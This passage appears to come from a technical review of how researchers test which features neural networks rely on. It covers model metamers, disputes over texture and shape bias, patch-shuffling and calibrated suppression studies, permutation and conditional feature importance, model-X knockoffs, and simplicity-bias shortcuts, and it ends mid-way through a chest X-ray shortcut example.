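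A network trained this way can also learn new shortcuts. Wang and colleagues added stylised images to the training data of their ten-class network. When given only 5% of the frequencies, the network recognised 98% of Siamese cats, but it also labelled 55% of the other images as Siamese cats. These frequencies seemed to carry the cat's shape, so relying on shape can be a shortcut too.

### Model metamers

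In all these tests, researchers decide in advance which information to keep. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues instead let the model determine what could change. They made model metamers, different inputs that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a model. The name comes from human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical.

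As in texture synthesis, Feather and colleagues started with noise and adjusted it until the activations at one stage of the model matched those for a natural image. But they matched each activation separately instead of pooling over positions, so the metamer had to preserve any layout information the model still held at that stage. Anything the model had discarded could vary. For example, if a stage computes only the sum of two pixels, an image with values of 0.2 and 0.6 has metamers with values of 0.4 and 0.4 or 0.8 and 0.

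In a network without feedback, later stages receive information only from earlier ones, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage and receive the same label. The model's success on its own metamers is therefore guaranteed, apart from small errors in the matching, and we learn something only by testing whether people or other models recognise them.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. People recognised most metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell at later stages, to close to chance (about 6%) at the last ones. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. The same happened with two networks trained to recognise spoken words, and with image networks trained without labels.

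A texture test could not have revealed this, because texturised photographs only show that a network tolerates one change chosen in advance, the scattering of an object's parts. Metamers can also reveal changes that nobody would have thought to try. They also show that texture bias does not fully explain how networks differ from people, since networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet had metamers that were just as hard for people to recognise.

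Like people, other networks mostly failed to recognise a standard ResNet-50's late-stage metamers. Across many models and stages, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks did. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. The study matched the late layers of several networks at once and produced natural-looking, recognisable images, while metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable.

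Adversarial training, which trains a network to classify images correctly despite tiny changes designed to mislead it, made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. People still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images. The adversarially trained networks that best resisted misleading changes did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers.

Metamers show what a model can't distinguish, which is different from what it relies on in ordinary photographs. A network may give the same label to a dog and to a patch of noise, yet use the dog's ears and fur when a dog is present. The search may also find some kinds of metamer more easily than others, so Feather and colleagues caution that differences between models could partly reflect the method. Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a model that only copied its input would have perfectly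 recognisable metamers but couldn't recognise anything.

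## Why do newer tests disagree about texture and shape?

Newer tests of texture and shape disagree partly because they measure different things. Cue-conflict images combine one class's shape with another class's texture to measure a network's preference, meaning which cue it follows when the two conflict. Suppression tests weaken one cue in ordinary photographs, and the resulting loss of accuracy indicates how much the network relies on that cue.

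Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, counting 3 units for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. A cat shape with elephant skin gives 3 units to "elephant" and 2 to "cat", so the network answers "elephant". In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues support "cat". If we remove the texture, "cat" still has 2 units and every other class has none, so accuracy doesn't fall. The network therefore follows texture whenever the two cues conflict, even though it can classify ordinary photographs by shape alone.

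The tests also disagree because it is hard to alter texture without altering shape, and harder still to alter both by the same amount.

### Problems with the cue-conflict images

In the cue-conflict experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, ResNet-50 mostly followed texture, while people nearly always followed shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the images distort this comparison.

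One problem is that the textures in cue-conflict images contain pieces of shape. Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on each class in these images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the texture cue correlated with accuracy on these shape-only images, which it shouldn't do if the textures contained no shape information. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on the edge drawings but not on the silhouettes, so the shape cue seems to consist mostly of local contours.

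The two cues are also unequal in strength. In one image, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard is unrecognisable. But when 22 people tried to name both cues in the images, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have strongly preferred shape partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

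In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add two objections. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in networks that pool evidence over the whole image. And participants in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

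Kim and colleagues also object that the shape-bias ratio scores a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture the same as one with 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

Finally, the original test allows only 16 answers, although the networks learned 1,000 classes. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and "rabbit" is not on the list, its second choice counts instead. With all labels allowed, networks trained on ImageNet recognised the shape cue in 4% of the images and the texture cue in 21%. The choice of list affects the shape-bias ratio less than it affects accuracy. ResNet-50's shape bias was 22% with the short list and 19% with the full one. But a ratio based on so few recognised images is weak evidence of how the network handles the rest.

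### Showing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains one cue, so there is no conflict. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs.

Each shape image is made by cutting out the object, blurring its interior and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. Each texture image is made by rearranging small patches taken from inside the object, away from its outline. In a study, 66 people were 99% accurate on the shapes and 87% accurate on the textures, with agreement of 0.98 and 0.80 respectively. With all labels allowed, networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

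They score a network by the rank of the correct label in its full list of predictions:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i,

where r_i is the rank for image i and N is the number of images. If the correct label comes first, second and fourth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. They calculate this separately for shape and texture, so a network can score high or low on both.

When shape and texture were measured separately, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 on shape and 0.57 on texture. On the old images, one network trained to resist large adversarial changes had a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% for the standard network. But its sensitivity to isolated shapes was only 0.43, below the standard network's 0.56, so its higher shape bias did not mean it had become better at recognising shapes.

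The near-tie does not show that ResNet-50 relies equally on shape and texture in photographs. The two scores come from different classes, and a network that can recognise the outline of an hourglass and the surface of a strawberry might use either cue to recognise a cat. White contours on black are also unlike ordinary photographs, so a low score on them could result from unfamiliar input.

Kim and colleagues checked their test with four kinds of training, including training on stylised images, that they expected to raise the preference for shape. All four did so on the new images. When the researchers repeated the analysis on classes without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four had a significant effect. The results may therefore apply only to classes chosen to be easy to recognise from one cue.

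### The same patches in two arrangements

Another way to avoid unequal textures is to build both images from the same pieces. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made pairs of images from 16 square patches. In one pair, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

They generated each pair with a diffusion model. At every step, the model predicted how to make the current image look more like a wolf and how to make a rearranged copy look more like an elephant. They put the second prediction back into the original arrangement and combined it with the first, so one set of patches could gradually form both animals.

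A network gets credit only if it recognises both images in a pair. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs. A network that used only the contents of the patches would give both images the same answer and score zero. Another network could use features that cross the borders between patches, but BagNets, which use only small regions of an image, performed near chance, so those features were not enough on their own.

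The scores varied widely across 86 networks, even among those with similar accuracy on ImageNet. A vision transformer trained on labelled images recognised both objects in 24% of pairs. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that had learned to match images with captions, did so in 78%. Their ImageNet accuracies were 76% and 75%. The best networks approached human performance.

Adversarial training and training on stylised images both raised shape bias in the cue-conflict test but barely changed this score, so a network can evidently follow texture less without getting better at using the arrangement of parts. Across all the networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

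Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61%. The score dropped sharply when they let patches in its middle layers exchange information only with close neighbours, but blocking exchange between close neighbours made little difference. The network was therefore combining information from distant parts of the image.

A network with a high score might still rely on local patches in ordinary photographs, where they do help to identify the object.

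### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly by suppressing texture, shape or colour in 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They tested 20 people and a range of networks. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose its category from a list of written names rather than icons.

They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges. They suppressed shape by cutting the image into a grid of patches and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels. They suppressed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

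The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals:

| Observer | Texture filtered | Coarse shuffle (3 by 3) | Fine shuffle (6 by 6) | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
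| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The standard ResNet50 lost far more accuracy from fine shuffling than from texture suppression. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With newer training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy under fine shuffling. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, gave the results closest to people's.

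The pattern also held on average across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where mean retained accuracy was 62% with the texture filter and 24% with fine shuffling. The order was the same in 88% of the classes. Exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, for which shuffling did unusually little harm.

The result also depended on the type of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks from scratch on medical images, removing colour often reduced performance substantially, as we might expect for skin lesions and stained tissue. But the effects varied a lot between medical datasets, one of which consisted of greyscale X-rays. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture and less on local shape than those trained on everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas are often easier to identify from a repeating pattern than from an outline. The networks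 for satellite images were less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour when they had first been trained on ImageNet.

### What patch shuffling destroys

The main difficulty is that patch shuffling changes more than shape. It creates new edges where patches meet, and it can move pieces of background into the middle of an object. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the new edges by copying only the lines between shuffled patches onto intact photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet50 retained 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle, so the lines may explain about half of the loss. The lines mattered much less in ConvNeXtV2, which retained 91% with the lines alone and 35% with the full shuffle.

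Fine shuffling can also disrupt texture. In a 224-pixel image, each patch of a 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A feature 33 pixels wide, like those in the largest BagNet, fits inside one patch in only about 2% of its possible positions. In the rest, it crosses a border and covers parts of different patches. A network that classified images purely from textures of that size would therefore do badly on the shuffled images too, and its drop in accuracy would be mistaken for reliance on local shape.

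The texture filter also removed less of its target than the shuffle did, according to Burgert and colleagues' own measures. They estimated texture from local contrast and high-frequency detail, and shape from how closely the edges matched those in the original. The filter left 52% of the texture score, while fine shuffling left 18% of the shape score. Models' performance might have dropped more under shuffling simply because shuffling altered the images more.

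They acknowledge that no filter isolates a feature perfectly. They repeated the comparison between types of image using Gaussian blur instead of the filter and patch rotation instead of shuffling, and found broadly similar patterns. This makes it less likely that one particular alteration produced the results, but it doesn't put texture and shape suppression on a common scale.

### Comparing alterations at equal damage

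Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that scale in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They argue that the loss of accuracy depends both on how much a network relies on a feature and on how much class information the alteration destroys. Measures of edges or fine detail can't separate these two effects. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by five pixels greatly lowers its shape score, although people can still see what it shows.

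Their measure, the Semantic Degradation Index, estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the classes apart:

1. Describe each unaltered image with a fixed set of handcrafted features, which record the strength of detail at several scales in 21 regions of the image.
2. Use the unaltered images to find up to 15 combinations of these features that best separate the 16 classes, by the multi-class version of Fisher's linear discriminant.
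3. Calculate J = S_B/S_W. S_B is the scatter between classes, Σ_k n_k‖μ_k − μ‖², where class k has n_k images and mean μ_k, and μ is the overall mean. S_W is the scatter within classes, the sum of squared distances from each image to its class mean.
4. Apply the same combinations to the altered images and calculate J again.

The index is

SDI = 1 − J(altered)/J(clean).

Suppose one class has values of 1 and 3 and another has 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, so S_B is 36, S_W is 4 and J is 9. If an alteration changes the first class to 3 and 5 and the second to 5 and 7, S_B falls to 4 while S_W stays the same. J is now 1, and the index is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. An index of zero means the classes are as easy to separate as before.

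Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which stretches some parts of an image and compresses others. They varied the strength of each alteration and compared five convolutional networks at strengths where the two had similar indices. All five retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape. This is the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

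### Did calibration cause the reversal?

The reversal may have come mostly from the change of alterations. Burgert and colleagues' main comparison used a bilateral filter and patch shuffling, and Jiang and colleagues replaced both. Before matching the indices, they tested each alteration at one representative strength:

| Network | Accuracy retained under blur | Accuracy retained under grid distortion |
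|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| Average | 68.3% | 72.3% |

Before calibration, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur. Calibration changed the order only for EfficientNet. To find out how calibration affects the earlier result, researchers would have to calculate the index for the original filter and for patch shuffling, then compare the two at equal index values.

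Neither replacement isolates its feature, either. At the representative settings, blur lowered one of the shape measures, the match between brightness gradients, to 57% of its original value, so some of the damage from blur may come from lost contours. Grid distortion lowered the same measure almost to zero, but the five-pixel shift shows that a change that leaves the shape recognisable might do the same. Grid distortion may bend a dog's outline but leave its head joined to its neck, whereas patch shuffling separates them.

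The index depends on handcrafted features, and two alterations that damage those features equally might differ in how much they damage the information that a network or a person can use. Jiang and colleagues found similar trends with three other measures of class separation, but they acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of features.

They also fitted the index on the same 800 clean images they used as its baseline. With up to 512 components and only 50 images per class, the fit can find combinations that separate these images by chance. If the features were Gaussian noise unrelated to the labels, and the fit used all 512 components, J would be about 1.9 on the images used for fitting and about 0.02 on new ones. An alteration could then lower J by disturbing these chance patterns, without destroying any real information about the class. Fitting the combinations on one set of photographs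 and calculating both values of J on another would remove this problem.

So the study makes a good case that unequal damage can mislead, but a weaker one that convolutional networks rely more on texture.

### Vision-language models

Studies of vision-language models, which produce text in response to images, show the same disagreements. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict images to a range of these models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. When the models chose from a list of classes, their shape bias was mostly between 53% and 74%, well above ResNet-50's score but below people's.

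Gavrikov and colleagues could move a model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by telling it in the prompt to identify the shape or the texture, without much effect on its accuracy. The images and the model's weights stayed the same, so a single shape-bias score can't describe a fixed property of a model that takes prompts.

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used altered photographs instead. Reducing photographs to edge drawings lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, by 15.1 percentage points, while shuffling patches lowered it by 2.3. The paper concluded that vision-language models rely on texture more than shape. But an edge drawing also lacks colour and most of the background, and in the same study the models used the background to identify objects hidden by a silhouette. For another model, InstructBLIP, the losses were much closer, at 9.9 and 7.0 points.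 The study didn't measure how much each alteration destroys, so its comparison has the same weakness as the one between patch shuffling and texture filtering.

A study of unfamiliar objects, by contrast, found that shape mattered more than texture. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five models an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether both could have that name. Removing parts, adding parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most. Changes of texture had a smaller effect, and changes of colour had almost none in most models. People ranked the kinds of change in much the same way but were stricter. After ten rounds of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were between 4 and 6.

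These ratings concern whether a name still applies, which is different from recognising an object. A person can identify a chair with no legs and still doubt that it should be called a chair. The steps were also unequal, since ten rounds of removing parts may change an object far more than a partial change of texture. Some high ratings may also reflect a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues gave one of the models pairs of completely different objects, it still answered "agree" about 30% of the time.

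*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids the conflict by testing separately whether models can match shapes and whether they can match textures while other properties change. Like REFINED-BIAS, it measures what a model can recognise rather than what it relies on.

### Where the two sides agree

Jiang and colleagues accept that a network can follow texture in conflicting images and still lose more accuracy when its shape information is weakened, so the original cue-conflict result and Burgert and colleagues' result can both be correct. Both groups say that their conclusions depend on the alterations they chose. Kim and colleagues consider completely separating texture from shape an unsolved problem.

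Comparing models under a single alteration is more reliable than comparing alterations, because every model receives the same damaged images. After fine shuffling, the standard ResNet50 kept 28% of its accuracy, a ResNet50 with newer training kept 62%, and people kept 76%. The standard network therefore depended more on the information that shuffling destroys, whatever we call that information. Part of the gain from newer training may come from familiarity with similar damage, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, because the training includes blanking out rectangles and pasting parts of one photograph into another.

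Much of the remaining dispute is about terminology. A patch of fur that includes the edge of an ear could count as texture or as local shape, and the two groups' alterations divide such features differently. Describing the alteration is less ambiguous than labeling the feature. For example, the standard ResNet50 lost 72% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled patches about 37 pixels wide.

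## How can one feature be replaced while the others keep their values?

Blurring or shuffling a photograph changes many features at once. In a table of patients' ages, weights and blood pressures, for example, each feature has its own column, so a researcher can replace one column with random values and keep the rest. If a trained model's predictions get worse, the model was using that feature. It is hard to choose replacement values that are plausible alongside the ones that stay.

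### Permutation importance

The simplest method, which the statistician Leo Breiman proposed in 2001, is to shuffle the column. The permutation importance of feature j is the resulting increase in loss:

VI_j = Σ_i [L(y_i, f(x_i′)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))],

where f is the model, L is the loss, y_i is the label of example i, and x_i′ is the example with a shuffled value of feature j. Shuffling keeps the feature's own distribution and all the relations among the other features. It destroys the feature's relation to the label, as intended, but also its relation to every other feature.

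Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this makes the measure misleading when features are correlated. If we shuffle a column that records pregnancy, for example, we test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. (A later version, written with Zhou, has the title *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.)

Suppose two standard Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.9. Their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. Shuffling one feature can pair a value of 2 with a value of −2, and that difference of 4 is about 8.9 standard deviations from zero. Pairs this extreme are rare even after shuffling, but about 34% of shuffled pairs differ by more than three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% of real pairs.

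Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on artificial data with ten features and known coefficients. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear models, which extrapolate along the same straight line everywhere.

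In a simpler case, the label depended only on x₁, and x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect of its own. A random forest's predictions did not vary with x₂ where there was data, but they did in the corners of the feature space that had none. Permutation importance correctly showed that the forest's output could depend on x₂, but it used shuffled points from outside the data distribution, and reliance concerns the model's decisions on ordinary data.

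### Drawing a plausible value

The alternative is to draw the new value from the feature's distribution given the other features in the same row. In the Gaussian example, if the second feature is −2, the first has a conditional mean of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. About 95% of draws fall between −2.7 and −0.9, so a value of 2 is practically impossible.

With real data, a feature's conditional distribution given the other features is rarely known. A common approximation is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, and add them back to the predictions. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) shows that, under suitable assumptions, the distribution of the resulting values approaches the true conditional distribution as the sample size grows.

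The approximation can still produce impossible values. If a feature must lie between 0 and 1, a prediction of 0.95 plus an error of 0.1 gives 1.05. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) avoid this by first converting each feature to Gaussian values with the same ranks. They shuffle the errors on that scale and convert back, so every new value is within the original range. The method reproduces the true distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features.

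Categorical features need a different sampler. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) uses a tree-based generative model that handles numerical and categorical features together. An example in the software package *xplainfi* (2026) uses this kind of model to redraw a penguin's body mass given its other features, including its home island.

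### What conditional draws miss

Plausible replacements, drawn conditionally on the other features, introduce a different error because they change a feature less when the others predict it well. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch derived the average increase in squared loss from shuffling a feature and from drawing it conditionally. If two standard Gaussian features have correlation ρ and one has coefficient β, shuffling that feature adds 2β² and a conditional draw adds 2β²(1 − ρ²). The conditional increase is 0.38β² at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.04β² at 0.99.

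When two features have a correlation of 1, neither can vary while the other is fixed. Suppose a table records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model uses only the Celsius column. The Fahrenheit value allows just one Celsius value, so the replacement equals the original and the model's predictions don't change. The test would miss the only feature the model uses. Replacing both columns together solves this problem of redundant features if the researcher knows that they belong together.

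### The conditional randomisation test

Conditional draws can also show whether a feature carries information about the label that the other features lack. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a feature null if the label is independent of it given all the others. They test this as follows:

1. Compute a statistic T that measures the feature's importance, such as the size of its coefficient in a fitted regression.
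2. Redraw the whole column K times, conditional on the other features and without looking at the labels.
3. Recompute the statistic for each redrawn column.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of redrawn statistics at least as large as T)/(K + 1).

This is the rank test with conditional draws as the surrogates, so a small p is evidence that the feature is not null. The test works no matter how the label depends on the features, but it requires knowing the distribution of the features.

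This test is also slow, because each redraw may require fitting a new model. In a simulation with 400 examples and 600 features, it took Candès and colleagues about three years of serial computing time. Their faster method, model-X knockoffs, took about six hours and detected somewhat fewer of the relevant features.

### Model-X knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of all the features at once, again made without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. For instance, if there are three features and the second and third are swapped, (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃), where X̃ denotes a knockoff.

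Redrawing each feature separately doesn't preserve the correlation between them. In the Gaussian example, the correlation between separate conditional draws of the two features would be 0.73 instead of 0.9.

Candès and colleagues also propose a second-order version, in which a swap only has to preserve means and covariances. The joint covariance matrix of the features and their knockoffs is then

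G = [Σ, Σ − D; Σ − D, Σ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, Σ is the covariance matrix of the real features, and D is a diagonal matrix. Each knockoff has the same covariance with every other feature as the original does. Only the covariance between a feature and its own knockoff can be lower, by the amount in D. For the two Gaussian features, D can be 0.2 for both, which gives these correlations:

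| | X₁ | X₂ | X̃₁ | X̃₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| X₂ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| X̃₁ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| X̃₂ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

A feature and its knockoff should be as different as possible, since comparing two nearly identical columns reveals little. But the exchange property doesn't allow both 0.8s here to be lowered at once. If the two features were exact duplicates, their knockoffs would have to be identical to them, and the method could detect nothing.

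The researcher trains a new model on the features and knockoffs together. For each feature, she subtracts the knockoff's importance from the original's to get a score W_j. A null feature is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many large positive ones are false. She selects the features with W_j ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold for which

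(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t)/(number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q.

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of null features among those selected, at or below q. If 30 scores are above the threshold and two are below its negative, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30, which is just low enough for q = 10%.

Candès and colleagues applied a slightly less strict version to 377,749 genetic variants from 4,913 people, some with Crohn's disease. They grouped strongly correlated variants and tested one from each group, because the method can't distinguish between near-duplicates. They made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the data.

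### When the feature distribution is wrong

If the features are not Gaussian, second-order knockoffs can fail to control the false discovery rate. Suppose two features are +1 or −1 at random, the label is their product, and a third feature agrees with that product 90% of the time. The third feature is null, since the first two determine the label. But it has no covariance with either of them, so its second-order knockoff can be pure noise. The real feature then predicts the label and the knockoff doesn't, so the score is positive, when a null feature's score should be equally likely to be positive or negative.

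Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, calculated how much such errors can raise the false discovery rate. For each null feature, they take the gap in log-likelihood between the real column and its knockoff, and measure how much larger that gap is under the true conditional distribution than under the assumed one. For any ε ≥ 0, the false discovery rate is at most q·e^ε plus the probability that this measure exceeds ε for some null feature. With q = 10% and ε = 0.2, the first term is 12.2%. The measure adds up over the examples, so a small flaw in the assumed distribution can matter more in a larger dataset. The bound describes the worst case, and the true rate may be much lower.

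Later methods try to match more than two moments. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) trains a generative network using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between whole distributions. *Multivariate rank via entropic optimal transport* (2021) reports that a generator trained with this measure did poorly in high dimensions.

*DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates knockoffs with a diffusion model and feeds them, along with the features, to a neural network. In simulations of gene activity, it detected more of the relevant genes than an older autoencoder-based method while keeping to the target false discovery rate. But its algorithm starts each knockoff from fresh noise, apparently without using the real row. Knockoffs made this way would be independent of the real features, whereas in the table above, X̃₁ and X₂ must have a correlation of 0.9, so it is hard to see how they could have the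 exchange property when features are correlated.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to features inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations into thousands of candidate features, so some will seem important by chance. Knockoffs need no assumptions about how the label depends on the features, but they require knowing the distribution of the features, so the paper's claim that its guarantee holds for any underlying distribution is too strong. Sparse autoencoder features are zero on most inputs, so their distribution is far from Gaussian.

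### Information about the label or use by the model

Knockoffs and the conditional randomisation test, as described so far, test the null hypothesis that the label is independent of the feature, given the other features. A different null hypothesis is that a particular model's output doesn't depend on the feature. Either hypothesis can be true when the other is false.

In the earlier four-bit example, the label is the product of the first three bits, and the fourth bit agrees with the label 90% of the time. Once the first three bits are known, the fourth adds no information about the label, so it is null. A perfect knockoff analysis of the data would therefore select the first three bits and leave out the fourth, which is the only bit the fourth-bit model uses.

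Conditional draws can miss this reliance even when we apply them to the model itself. If we redraw the fourth bit given the other three, it still agrees with the label 90% of the time, so the model's accuracy stays at 90%. Its individual answers do change, in 18% of cases. To find out whether a model uses a feature, we therefore have to compare its outputs before and after the draw, not just its average accuracy or loss. (Shuffling the fourth bit would lower the accuracy to 50%.)

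In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) test a model's outputs directly. They argue that strict independence is the wrong null hypothesis for a neural network, because changing any input changes the output at least slightly. They instead test whether the output on a given example is more extreme than the outputs we would expect after redrawing the feature.

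This question is narrower than whether the model uses the feature. In one of their simulations, a network learned to add up the absolute values of 25 inputs, so it used all of them. An input counted as important only if its value came from an unusual distribution centred on 4, instead of the background distribution centred on 0. A feature with a typical value can therefore be judged unimportant even though the network uses it.

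Burns and colleagues tested the image classifier Inception v3 by replacing patches of 50 photographs with content from an inpainting model, which fills gaps to fit their surroundings. The test selected 72 of 222 hand-chosen patches. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 97% to 5%. Replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it to 81%, and the test selected that patch too. The inpainting model had filled the sky with something unrealistic, so this was probably a false positive. The researchers could see the mistake in the image, but a similar mistake would be harder to spot in a row of numbers.

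### Randomising one half of an image

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images from two blocks, either of which could identify the class. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck. The digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

After training four types of convolutional network on these images, they randomised one block at a time. To randomise the digit, they replaced it with a digit from a randomly chosen image of either class and kept the vehicle. All four networks were 100% accurate on the original images. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the vehicles had no effect. Yet a GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%, so the networks had not used a feature they could have learned.

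Sampling the new digit conditional on the vehicle would have hidden this result. A car always comes with a 0, so one 0 would replace another and the networks would keep their accuracy. Unconditional replacement creates combinations that never occur in training, such as a 0 above a truck, but here that conflict shows which block the network relies on. Each block is also a normal image on its own, so unfamiliar content is a less likely explanation than it is for blurred or shuffled photographs.

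Networks relied on the simpler feature even when it was less reliable. Shah and colleagues built artificial data with one simple feature, which let a single threshold classify examples with 95% accuracy, and many complex features, along which the classes alternated in seven bands. Each complex feature predicted the label perfectly, and networks trained on those features alone reached 100% accuracy. With the simple feature included, test accuracy was about 95%, and it fell to 50% when the researchers randomised that feature. Averaging several networks or training them to resist adversarial changes didn't make them use the complex features.

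Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations like these use partly synthetic data because its features are easier to define. Ordinary photographs don't come in two blocks, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings extend to real data.

*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (Farndale, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) uses the digit-and-vehicle images to show that networks that learn without labels can take the same kind of shortcut. The paper then turns to microscope images of tissue, in which each channel shows a different protein. A standard method classified broad cell types with 88% accuracy but made a subtler distinction among T cells with only 57%. Making the network learn from each part of the image separately raised accuracy on the T cells to 81%.

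## Can matched surrogates find shortcuts in practice?

Matched surrogates can find a shortcut in practice, but usually only one that someone already suspects. They can also show whether a particular model uses the shortcut, which is different from whether the dataset contains it.

A typical case is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so drains predict the diagnosis in a collection of X-rays, and a classifier could learn to look for the drain instead of the collapse. A researcher who suspects this could proceed as follows:

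1. Name the shortcut (the drain) and the intended signal (the appearance of the lungs).
2. Make images that keep the shortcut and lose the signal, for example by leaving each patient's drain in place and replacing the lungs with those of a randomly chosen patient.
3. Make the reverse, with the original lungs and the drains removed.
4. Make a control that has neither. If a model beats chance on it, something is leaking, such as the outline of the edited area.
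5. Test the existing model on all three sets, train new models on them, and ask people to classify the same images.

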